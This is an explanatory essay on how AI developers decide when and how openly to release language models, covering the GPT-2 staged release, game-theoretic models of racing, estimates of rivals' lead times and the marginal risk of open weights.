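# Deciding when and how openly to release a language model, given what other developers are about to do

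## What a release decision involves and why rivals matter to it

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict what comes next in a passage by training on very large amounts of text. Training produces numbers called parameters or weights, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable hardware can run the model. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek and Moonshot in China, build models that write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks. Many of these abilities can be used for harm as well as good. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help both the people who repair it and the people who break into it.

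Releasing a language model means making it available to anyone outside the company that developed it. Once training ends, the developer has to decide whether to release the model and, if so, when and to whom. Early release brings revenue, users and outside scrutiny, while waiting gives the developer time to test the model and build safeguards. The value of waiting depends on what other developers do. If a rival already offers a model that gives users, including those who intend harm, about the same abilities, waiting protects few people and loses the developer customers. If no rival has such a model, or if the rivals that do are also waiting, the delay may keep a dangerous ability out of public hands for months.

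### The range of release options

Developers can release a model to varying degrees. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, based on systems that developers made public between 2018 and 2022. The five options below simplify these levels.

| Option | What people outside the company get | Can the developer reverse it? |
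|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing; they may not know that the model exists | Yes, every other option stays open |
| Paper only | A description of the method and results, sometimes with code | No for the knowledge, yes for the model |
| Restricted access | Chosen users or partners send requests to the model on the developer's servers | Yes |
| Public access on the developer's servers | Anyone who signs up can send requests | Yes |
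| Open weights | A copy of the parameters to download, run and modify | No |

With both kinds of server access, the company keeps the weights, and users reach the model through a web page or an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives Anthropic's Claude 4 as an example of API access, and Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples of open weights. People often call open-weight models "open source", but most of their developers don't release the training data and code.

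The last column of the table matters most when a developer is unsure. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes open-weight release as one-directional, because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are out. Users can also retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards, and one person who does this can share the altered copy with everyone else.

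Server access, by contrast, can end within a minute. In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and the model went offline three days after its public launch, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The programmer Simon Willison was sending it a test message about every minute that evening, and the log he posted shows one succeeding just before 6:58 p.m. Pacific time and the next failing at 6:59 (Willison, 2026). Anthropic had restored access worldwide by July 1, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

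Withdrawing a model stops future use but does not undo what users have already made with it. Thieves can also steal the weights, and a competitor can train its own model on a hosted model's answers, a technique called distillation. Restricting downloads to approved people gives even less control, because recipients can share the file. Solaiman gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights leaked 12 days after its developer began offering it only as a hosted service.

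People who can download a model cannot always use it. Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, eleven days after opening hosted access, and recommended at least 64 specialised chips to run it. A small hospital without those chips could download the weights but get no use from them.

A developer can also use a staged release, in which it publishes smaller versions first, or admits fewer people first, and widens access as evidence comes in. Rivals may act in the meantime, but starting with restricted access seems the safe default otherwise, because the developer can still release the weights openly later.

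### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

Commey's main point is that withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get a comparable ability. A rival's release is one such way. Withholding therefore has its full effect during the developer's lead time, which is the period before a rival has, or releases, an equivalent model.

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives a compact way to state the problem. A *payoff* is a number for how good an outcome is for one party, counting everything that party cares about. Commey writes a laboratory's payoff as its profit minus the share of the harm from its release policy that the laboratory takes into account. That share may be small, because much of the harm falls on people who cannot make the laboratory compensate them.

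Suppose developers A and B have just finished training equivalent models. Each can release now or hold for six months while it builds safeguards. The numbers here are illustrative. The market is worth 6 points. A developer that releases alone takes all 6, and if both release at the same time, now or in six months, each gets 3. If either model is released now, without safeguards, each developer loses 4 points from the resulting harm, through damaged reputation, legal trouble and regret. The second model adds no further harm, because anyone who wants to misuse a model already has the first. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

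| | B holds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 3, 3 | −4, 2 |
| **A releases** | 2, −4 | −1, −1 |

A's *best response* is the choice that gives A the highest payoff for a given choice by B. If B holds, A gets 3 by holding and 2 by releasing (6 for the market, less 4 for the harm), so A should hold. If B releases, A gets −4 by holding, since it suffers the harm and loses the market. Releasing gives A −1, so it should release, even though its own model is the same in both cases.

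An *equilibrium* is a set of choices in which each party's choice is a best response to the other's. This game has two equilibria, one in which both developers hold and one in which both release. Each developer is 4 points better off when both hold, but if both release, neither can reach that outcome by switching alone.

A usually cannot see B's plans, so it has to act on a probability. Let *p* be the chance that B holds. Holding then gives A an average payoff of 3*p* − 4(1 − *p*), and releasing gives 2*p* − (1 − *p*), so holding is better when *p* is above three quarters. If the harm is *h* points instead of 4, the condition becomes *p* > 3/*h*. A developer that puts the harm at 12 points should hold even if it thinks B is only 30 percent likely to do the same. One that puts it at 2 should release whatever B does, because *p* would have to exceed 1.5 for holding to be better. If both developers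 put the harm at 2 and release, each gets 1 point, although each would have got 3 if both had held. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

The example leaves out a good deal. Real models are rarely exact equivalents, developers do not choose at the same instant, and a second release can add harm if it is cheaper to use or easier to modify than the first. But the decision in the example depends mainly on how much harm a release would cause and how likely other developers are to withhold their models, and both were in dispute the first time a laboratory made such a decision in public.

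### GPT-2 and the first staged release

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI, then little known outside AI research, announced a language model called GPT-2. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 117 million for its predecessor, and it could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of mostly coherent prose, which earlier models could not. OpenAI published a paper and the smallest of the model's four versions, but withheld the three larger ones, the training data and the training code. In its announcement, OpenAI said it feared the model could be used to write misleading news articles, impersonate people, produce fake or abusive social media posts, and generate spam and phishing messages.

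In May OpenAI described its plan as a staged release. According to its later report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the purpose was to leave time between models to analyze risks and benefits. OpenAI released the 124-million-parameter version in February, the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. Commey counts 264 days between the announcement and the release of the largest version's weights.

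From the beginning, OpenAI considered rivals when deciding how to release GPT-2. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, quotes a senior OpenAI employee on a Google blog post from January 2019 that described writing long, realistic articles as an exciting use for a related model. OpenAI staff concluded that Google was close behind and would not treat this ability as a danger, and they wanted to speak first to frame the debate. They also saw the delay in releasing GPT-2 as practice. Few were sure that GPT-2 was dangerous, but they expected later models to be, and thought publication habits would take years to change.

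The plan could work only if everyone else who could build GPT-2 also waited. Many people could build it. The methods were already published and the training text came from the public internet, so the main barrier was computing power, which Shevlane puts at $25,000 to $50,000. No one could order them all to wait. The papers accepted at one large machine learning conference in 2020 came from nearly 500 organisations, and more than half of the papers came from universities, which have little power to stop a researcher from publishing.

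In an August 2019 update, OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. NVIDIA, the chip maker, had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters, over five times the size of the one OpenAI was withholding. Nobody had yet published a model as large as the full GPT-2. OpenAI concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible". According to a footnote, it was difficult partly because such talks require candour about unreleased systems, and because it was often unclear whom to approach at another company.

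Several companies did wait, for different reasons. Hugging Face, a start-up committed to open research, said it would not publish a larger model until OpenAI did. AI21, an Israeli company, thought the danger was overstated but followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect for colleagues. NVIDIA published its training code but withheld the weights, which the OpenAI employee attributed to fear of bad publicity.

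The hardest case was Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, who announced in June 2019 that he had reproduced the largest GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. The project had taken him some 200 hours and about $43,000 worth of computing power, which Google gave him free. Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, called him and went through the possible misuses in more detail than OpenAI had published. Leahy took the point about harm but still leaned towards release. He then spoke to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that studies how to make very advanced AI safe. The researcher conceded that GPT-2 itself would probably do little damage, but argued that the important thing was to establish that laboratories may take their time without others undercutting them. Leahy changed his mind at once and kept the model back. The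 argument about cooperation persuaded him after the one about harm had failed, and he heard it only because he had announced his plan in advance and was willing to talk. His model later proved much weaker than the original, and he went on to co-found EleutherAI, a collective that made a public case for releasing models.

Two other groups released models without first consulting OpenAI's policy staff. On August 22, two days after OpenAI's update, two graduate students at Brown University published a 1.5-billion-parameter replication, which they had also trained on free computing power from Google. One of them told Shevlane that a patient person could have done it for less than $10,000. In September a team at the software company Salesforce published a model of 1.6 billion parameters. Shevlane finds a commercial motive behind the free computing power. Google and NVIDIA sell competing hardware,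 and each gained when researchers trained large models on its own. Such a supplier's payoff is quite different from the one in the table above, and OpenAI's arguments about misuse did not address it.

The table does fit one group rather well, because it withheld its model while others withheld theirs and released it after they had released theirs. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built Grover, a GPT-2-style model specialised in writing fake news. At first they gave the largest version only to researchers who asked by email. In September 2019 they published it, on the grounds that others had by then released similar models and little harm could follow.

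The episode also shows that a delay is less likely to last when there are more rivals. If five groups are each 90 percent likely to hold, and decide independently, the chance that all five hold is only 59 percent, below the three quarters required in the example above. The groups were not in fact independent, since OpenAI's example clearly led some of them to wait, but a single publication was enough to end the delay.

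Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success and estimates that it took four to seven months before someone with bad intentions could have downloaded a model similar to the full GPT-2. OpenAI was still withholding the full model in the last weeks of its schedule, when others had already released similar ones. When OpenAI published the final version in November, it acknowledged that larger models had come out since August and said it had kept to its plan to provide a complete test case. Shevlane's interviewee admitted that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision.

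By November 2019, OpenAI had reported no strong evidence that GPT-2 was being misused. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the abuse it later found with GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, often took forms it had not expected, such as spam for dubious medical products.

This kind of delay would be far harder to arrange for such a model now. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, a developer reports spending about three hours and $73 to train a model that scores higher than GPT-2, which originally cost about $43,000 to train. As replication gets cheaper, more people would have to hold back their models for a delay to work, so a developer cannot decide whether to delay by examining only its own model.

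### The questions a developer has to answer

A developer with a capable new model faces six questions, and the later ones depend on the answers to the earlier.

1. What do rivals have now, and how soon are they likely to release it?
2. How much risk would a release add to what would exist without it?
3. Should the developer release ahead of its rivals (preemption), wait, or follow them?
4. How open should the release be, given that open weights are permanent and can also serve as a weapon against competitors who sell access?
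5. What can a written policy promise in advance, when the right choice depends on rivals whose plans are unknown?
6. Can the developer change what its rivals will do, by agreement or through law?

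## Estimating what rivals have and when they will release it

For each rival, a developer needs to estimate the probability that it already has an equivalent model and a distribution over the date on which it will release one. These are separate estimates because a rival may finish a model and keep it inside the company for months. It seems best to start from how far apart developers usually are, and then adjust for whatever the developer knows about that rival.

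### How far apart developers are

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a rough estimate of how far apart developers are on November 30, 2026, when he announced that his company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. He wrote that American developers usually stay within a few months of one another and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He sees the competition more closely than most people do, but he was also arguing that six weeks is a substantial delay, which gave him a reason to describe the leads as short.

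In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI measured how far the best open-weight models lagged behind the best closed ones, using a single score that combines results from many benchmarks. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model and counted the time since the best model of any kind was last not significantly better. The average gap was four months, compared with three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025. The test was lenient, because an open-weight model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in just 5 percent of resampled comparisons. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher, the gap grew to six months.

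The gap also varies by ability. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for hacking, where the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested the earlier GLM-5.2, released in June, and found that it did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on narrow hacking tasks and Opus 4.5, from the previous November, on longer exercises. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. A developer whose main worry is hacking should use these figures rather than the general average.

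Benchmarks probably make open-weight models look closer to closed ones than they are. Developers can tune a model to tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to 10 months behind on private ones. Epoch adds that the leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models, so its comparison leaves those out. If closed models typically spent two months in testing before release, a developer that had just finished training one would be about six months ahead of open weights when the published gap was four.

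A tie on a single test is even weaker evidence. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026) reported that on August 20, 2026, Grok 4.6, from Elon Musk's company xAI, tied Claude Opus 5 at the top of an index of agent tasks. Less than a month later, Musk rated the next version, Grok 4.7, as only roughly equal to Opus 5.

Lead times also depend partly on what the leader does. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them closely. Followers can train on the leader's answers, copy efficiency gains it has proven, buy similar training data more cheaply, read its researchers' blog posts or steal its secrets. This is one analyst's estimate, and nobody can observe how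 far behind China would be if it could not follow. Still, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that being ahead accelerates the field. A developer that estimates its lead from past releases is therefore estimating how fast rivals move when they can learn from a released model.

### Evidence about a particular rival

Computing power limits what a rival can train. Anthropic calls it the most important ingredient in frontier models, and buying chips at scale costs billions of dollars, which is hard to hide. Outsiders still have to guess how many chips a rival has. In early 2025, after DeepSeek's R1 model surprised many people, Amodei told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek probably had about 50,000 chips. He was relying on the research firm SemiAnalysis, and DeepSeek had not confirmed the figure. The mix of chips also mattered, because one of the three kinds was unsuitable for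 training the base model.

Even an exact count would leave much uncertain. Amodei estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly fourfold a year. At that pace, a rival spending a quarter as much as the leader would match the leader's model a year later without copying anything, and sooner if it copied. Amodei had regarded DeepSeek as probably the most capable Chinese developer for over a year before R1, so a developer that follows its rivals continuously should be surprised less often than the public.

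Hiring and transfers show what a company is working on but reveal little about what it has already built. By November 2026, Anthropic had moved dozens of people from its training and inference teams to security, alignment and monitoring, and was shifting well over 100 in that direction, according to Business Today. A rival could reasonably expect this to delay Anthropic's next model, but could not conclude much about models Anthropic had already trained. Smaller-scale research was also continuing.

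Leaks are one of the few direct sources of evidence about unreleased models. News of Claude Mythos, for example, got out before Anthropic announced it. But leaks can be out of date, garbled or planted, and a leak that a training run has ended does not show whether the model is good or whether its developer plans to release it. Independent tests are more reliable but come after the release. CAISI, a US government testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, and that it was still well below the best closed American models.

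A developer's own progress is also evidence of what rivals have. Rivals read the same papers, buy similar chips and hire from the same pool of researchers, so a developer that has just reached a new ability should suspect that others have reached it or soon will. In April 2026, AISI recorded two of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began, one in Anthropic's Mythos Preview and the other in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The inference is strongest when the new ability came from a larger training run using known methods, and weaker when it came from an idea the developer has kept to itself.

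Estimating a rival's progress can also go badly wrong. American physicists worked on the atomic bomb partly because they feared Germany was close to having one. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known Germany would fail (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*).

### Announcements and forecasts

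Rivals also talk about their own plans. They know those plans better than anyone else does, but they have reasons to mislead. A company may say a strong model is coming soon because it wants to keep customers from leaving, attract investors or persuade a competitor that racing is pointless.

In June 2026, Musk said that early tests put Grok 4.5 close to Anthropic's Claude Opus and perhaps above it, and that new models trained from scratch would follow every month for the rest of the year (NDTV Profit, *Elon Musk Unveils Grok 4.5 Private Beta, Claims AI Rivals Claude Opus*, 2026). The testing company Artificial Analysis then ranked Grok 4.5 fourth, behind Opus 4.8 and two other models (The Decoder, *Grok 4.5 is so cheap compared to Fable 5 and GPT 5.5*, 2026). Musk was about right that Grok 4.5 was close to Opus, but it did not exceed Opus on that index.

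In mid-September, 凤凰网's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026) reported Musk saying that Grok 4.8 would finish training that week. Eight weeks later, on November 10, the model was still unreleased. Musk said it had finished pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, but was still in reinforcement learning, in which it learns from scored attempts at tasks. A developer who says a model has "finished training" may mean only pretraining.

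Musk also said on November 10 that Grok 4.8 was not as good as Claude Opus 5.5, and that Grok 5 "should exceed Opus 5.5" in two or three months, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). He gave no test results to support the forecast. The admission deserves more weight because it was against his commercial interest. Anthropic had introduced two stronger models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, the day before, so even if the forecast proves right, it is of little use to a developer deciding whether to release a model at their level.

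Exaggerating one's capabilities can backfire. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, he hoped the United States would believe it was far behind and give way. American planners did believe the Soviet Union was ahead, but they responded by building missiles faster. In 1961 they learned that the United States had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had four. An AI company that overstates its next model's capabilities to discourage competitors may likewise persuade them to hurry.

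Announced delays are hard to check too. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for the training run that Amodei postponed, or will see when it really starts. The article cites Anthropic's October IPO filing, which already disclosed a delay of more than a month, as better evidence. A false statement in the filing carries legal risk, so a rival can give the filing more weight than an essay or a post.

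### Turning the evidence into a hazard rate

A developer can turn these judgements into probabilities by expressing them as a hazard rate, the rate at which it expects a rival to release an equivalent model, given that none has yet. Suppose it estimates a constant rate of 0.2 a month. The chance that no rival has released such a model after *t* months is then e^(−0.2*t*), and the average wait is 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5 months. The chance of a release is 1 − e^(−0.6), or 45 percent, within three months and 70 percent within six.

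The rate in this example is in line with the measured gaps. If a developer knows only that equivalents take four months to appear on average, it can start with a rate of 1 ÷ 4, or 0.25 a month. An average of six and a half months gives about 0.15. When several rivals act independently, their rates can be added. If one has a rate of 0.2 and another 0.1, the combined rate is 0.3, and the chance that at least one releases within three months is 59 percent.

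The same formula can be used in reverse to turn a public forecast into a rate. An even chance of an equivalent Grok model within three months gives a rate of 0.23 for xAI. A one-in-three chance, which seems more reasonable given the record above, gives 0.14.

A constant rate is a simplification, since it implies that the expected wait is always another five months, however long the developer has already waited. That cannot be right for a rival that started training last week. Suppose instead that the rate is 0.05 per month for two months, while the rival completes its tests, and 0.5 in the third. The chance of a release within three months is again 45 percent, but the chance within the first two is only 10 percent, compared with 33 percent under the constant rate. That difference would matter a great deal to a developer that needs two months to build safeguards.

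Suppose a newspaper reports that the rival has finished an equivalent model. Before the report, the developer put the chance of this at 25 percent. It expected a rival with a finished model to release it at a rate of 0.5 a month, and one without a finished model at 0.1, which gives an average hazard rate of 0.2. Reporters sometimes get such stories wrong, so the developer estimates how much more likely the report is if the story is true than if it is false. If it is six times as likely, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, multiplies the odds by six, from 1:3 to 6:3. The chance that the rival has the model rises to two thirds, and the hazard rate rises to 0.37.

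The chance of a release within three months rises from 39 percent to 60 percent. The starting figure is 39 percent rather than 45 because the absence of news is also evidence. If three months pass with no release and no leak, the chance that the rival had a finished model at the start falls from 25 percent to 9 percent. A vague rumour that would have circulated whether or not the rival had a finished model has a likelihood ratio of one, so it should not change the estimate.

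The details of a leak matter as much as its reliability. Suppose the reporter adds that the rival intends to hold the model back, and the developer finds this credible enough to cut its estimated release rate for a finished model from 0.5 to 0.1. The overall rate then falls to 0.1. The rival is more likely to have an equivalent model than the developer had thought, but less likely to release it soon. If a rival is known for holding models back, its silence is also weak evidence about what it has.

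None of these inputs is precise. The ratio of six is a guess, and two people at the same company could easily choose three and 10. With the other numbers unchanged, those ratios give three-month chances of 52 and 66 percent. Writing the numbers down at least lets them see whether their disagreement would change the decision. The company also needs the same rate to work out how much harm a delay would prevent.

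### Whether better information makes a race safer

A developer deciding alone benefits from a better estimate of what rivals have and when they will release it. It is less clear that everyone benefits when all developers know more about each other, because that knowledge changes how each of them behaves.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winning team's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 point if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The paper calls *e*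 enmity, and it ranges from 0, when a team does not mind who wins, to 1, when losing is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues found the equilibrium under three conditions. With *n* teams:

- If no team knows any capability, including its own, all choose the same safety level, μ/(*en*), or full safety if that comes to more than 1.
- If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a limit of 1. Strong teams are careful, and weak ones gamble.
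- If every team knows every capability, the leader's safety depends on its margin over the runner-up. With a margin of Δ, it chooses Δ/*e*, up to 1.

The table shows the chance of disaster from their formulas for two teams in two cases. A larger μ means that capability matters more and skimping on safety matters less.

| What the teams know | High enmity (*e* = 1, μ = 2) | Lower enmity and μ (*e* = 0.5, μ = 0.5) |
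|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 50% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In both columns, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, not even their own. Armstrong and colleagues call this a "curse of too much information". In the high-enmity column, the risk is highest when capabilities are public. When teams know only their own capability, a reckless team wins only if all the others are weak too, because a strong, careful team would beat it. When capabilities are public, two strong teams that are close in capability both cut corners. But in the other column, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge, so the paper's results do not support secrecy in general.

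AI developers may have been completely ignorant of their relative progress in 2013, as the paper suggests, because nobody knew how hard the problem was or which methods would work. Companies now test their own models every day, so the useful comparison for them is between private and public knowledge, on which Emery-Xu and colleagues reach a different conclusion.

They keep most of the model, with two states in place of the teams, but drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. A state's chance of winning now depends on how far ahead it is and on a number *m*, called decisiveness. A state that leads by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*md*)), where e is again 2.718. A state could get a lead of 0.1 by giving up a tenth of full safety. With *m* at 1, that lead wins 52 percent of the time, so the outcome is nearly all luck. The chance of winning rises to 65 percent with *m* at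 6 and 99 percent with *m* at 50.

As *m* grows without limit, the equilibrium under public information becomes the one that Armstrong and colleagues found. Both papers find that greater enmity raises the risk and that knowing nothing is at least as safe as knowing one's own capability. They differ when luck plays a large part, because Emery-Xu and colleagues then find public information safer than private information. In the case they plot, the ranking changes at an *m* of about 6. When luck matters this much, a small lead rarely decides the outcome, so close rivals gain little from neglecting safety. A state that learns it is far behind still has a reason to stop racing, and a leader that learns it is far ahead has room to be careful.

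The paper illustrates this with cases from the Cold War. The Soviet Union revealed its progress by launching Sputnik in October 1957. The United States, which was close behind, hurried and had its own satellite in orbit four months later. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret, and its rivals did not respond with a race. In the missile race, the gap was large and the facts were hidden, and openness would probably have helped. These cases fit the theory, but each has other possible explanations. The paper also describes decisiveness as hard to measure and infers it from how certain people sounded, as when physicists stopped publishing on nuclear fission once a bomb looked feasible.

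A single language model release is probably not very decisive, because customers can switch between models and a company that loses one launch can compete in the next. This favours letting rivals know roughly where each other stands. A developer that expects the first very powerful AI to settle the whole contest would see much higher stakes in a small lead. Amodei made a similar argument to ChinaTalk in 2025, saying that if the United States and China were neck and neck, both would keep pushing ahead, whereas a two-year lead might leave six months to spend on safety. In the model with public information, the leader's safety also rises with its lead.

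Both papers start by assuming a race with only one winner. This fits releases poorly, because the second and third developers' models reach the public too. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a version in which the loser's safety counts. If the winner's and loser's safety count equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither knows its own capability, each chooses a safety level 45 percent lower than when only the winner's safety counts, provided the level in that case was below the maximum. Each side is less careful because part of the benefit of its care goes to the other.

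Neither model covers a common situation in AI, where one developer learns about a rival without the rival knowing. Suppose a developer hears privately that a competitor is two months behind. It can plan around that estimate, and the competitor has no new reason to hurry. If the developer then announces how advanced its own model is, the competitor learns that it is close behind and may speed up, which would make the two-month estimate wrong.

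## How much risk a release adds when others have an equivalent model

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds to what would exist without it. Releasing a model that helps people break into computer networks may add little risk if they can already download an equally good one. This reasoning matters most for open weights, because a developer that misjudges its rivals cannot take the weights back.

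### The simple case

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish the weights of a new model, and no equivalent open-weight model exists yet. The first to be released will cause a steady amount of harm each month, and a second will add none. The developer considers only the next 12 months because it expects newer models to have made this one irrelevant by then.

Compared with waiting 12 months, publishing now adds 12 months of harm if no rival would release an equivalent in that time. If a rival would release one sooner, after *T* months, the harm would begin then anyway, so publishing now adds only *T* months. The expected added harm is therefore the monthly harm multiplied by the average time until a rival would have released, with any time over 12 months counted as 12.

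That expected time follows from the rivals' hazard rate, λ. The chance that no rival has released by month *t* is e^(−λ*t*), and adding this up over 12 months gives (1 − e^(−12λ)) ÷ λ. At a rate of 0.2 a month, that is 0.91 ÷ 0.2, or about 4.5 months of harm instead of 12.

| Rivals' combined hazard rate if the developer holds back | Months of harm that publishing now adds |
|---|---|
| 0 (no rival will release) | 12 |
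| 0.1 | 7.0 |
| 0.2 | 4.5 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 |
| A rival has already released | 0 |

The added harm depends heavily on whether a rival will actually release an equivalent model. Chinese companies have published many of the strongest open-weight models, but The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) suggests that limits on this openness may now be necessary. If a developer expects rivals to publish an equivalent at a rate of 0.2 per month, the added harm is 4.5 months. It rises to 6.8 months if the developer also sees a 30 percent chance that no rival will publish one this year.

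A rival's hosted model is only a partial equivalent of an open one, because its owner can refuse requests and close accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* gives the example of Anthropic, which banned users whose work with Claude could have supported biological weapons development. Anthropic could see what they were doing partly because the model ran on its own systems. Suppose the only coming rival is a hosted model, again at a rate of 0.2, whose safeguards stop 70 percent of the harm an open model would do. Publishing the weights then adds the full harm for the first 4.5 months and 70 percent of it for the other 7.5, which is equivalent to 9.8 months of full harm. If the safeguards stop only 20 percent, the total is equivalent to 6 months.

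### EleutherAI's argument for releasing

The classic statement of this reasoning is a 2021 blog post by EleutherAI, which replied to people who thought it unsafe to build a public version of GPT-3, whose weights OpenAI had not released. EleutherAI had formed in July 2020 to build one. Connor Leahy, one of the collective's founders, had earlier decided not to release his copy of GPT-2.

The central claim of EleutherAI's post was that more than 99 percent of the damage from GPT-3 was done the moment OpenAI published the paper describing it, because the paper showed that such a model was possible and that building one mostly meant scaling up a simple, known design. According to EleutherAI, OpenAI had estimated its own lead over replications at about six months at best. The post argued that if volunteers with donated computing power could build a GPT-3, almost anyone could. It named six large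 models from well-funded groups, including Megatron-LM, Switch Transformer, HyperCLOVA, PanGu-α and Wudao 2.0, and noted that these were only the publicly known ones.

EleutherAI also expected the most dangerous 1 percent of bad actors to do more than 99 percent of the harm, and it thought that trying to keep the technology from them was futile. It didn't think delay would protect the public from propaganda and fake text either, since troll farms were already cheap. In its post, EleutherAI called language models a "Photoshop for text" and argued that society had coped with Photoshop without banning it or restricting the study of image manipulation.

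EleutherAI weighed the added risk against the benefits to safety research. Researchers need a model's weights to work out what happens inside it, and some abilities worth studying appear only in large models. GPT-3 had already been in use without catastrophe, so EleutherAI was confident that models of that size could not end the world. It wanted outside researchers to study them before later models became truly dangerous.

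The post makes one exception. EleutherAI would not release a model of unprecedented size, "say one quadrillion parameters" (more than 5,000 times as large as GPT-3), because nobody could know what such a system might do. EleutherAI was therefore not claiming that open release is safe in general, and it would have withheld a model if it had been far ahead of everyone else.

The argument that a release adds little risk when others have equivalent models is weakest where it assumes that bad actors have them too. Companies and large institutes held the models on EleutherAI's list. According to Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, each of the collective's main models, from GPT-Neo to the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, was the largest publicly available English model of its type when it came out. Someone who could neither build a model nor get access to a closed one therefore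 gained something from each release.

The argument depends on people who have no other way to get an equivalent model doing very little of the harm. If a share *s* of the harm comes from people who could get an equivalent some other way, the release adds only 1 − *s* of the figure in the table. If *s* is 99 percent, 4.5 months of harm shrinks to less than two days' worth, but if *s* is 50 percent, it is still more than two months' worth. EleutherAI gave no data for either of its 99 percent figures. OpenAI later found people using GPT-3 to write spam for dubious medical products, which does not look like the work of the most dangerous 1 percent, though it was also a fairly minor harm.

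The benefits of a release also depend on who lacks an equivalent model. EleutherAI's releases were so useful to university researchers because they could not examine the internals of GPT-3 or Wudao. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a statement to a US Senate forum, Biderman reports that hundreds of researchers had used the models. But once a good open model exists, the next one adds less to both research and risk. A developer that discounts the harm of its release because rivals have equivalent models should discount the benefits in the same way. NTIA, a US government agency, took roughly this approach in its report on open weights, which analysed marginal risks and marginal benefits together.

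### Measuring what a release adds

EleutherAI argued from general knowledge of the field. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out what it would take to check such a claim. For one specific kind of misuse, the analyst goes through six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
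3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (Kapoor et al., 2024) presents a framework for assessing how much risk open models add beyond closed models and existing technology. It applies the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and finds the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies may still be right about the danger, but on their own they do not show that open models have increased it.

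Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automatically finding security flaws. Attackers had used automated tools for years, defenders could use the new models too, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open ones. The researchers judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because users could adapt an open image generator to a particular person, share the adapted version with people who had no skill in editing images, and run it on a phone.

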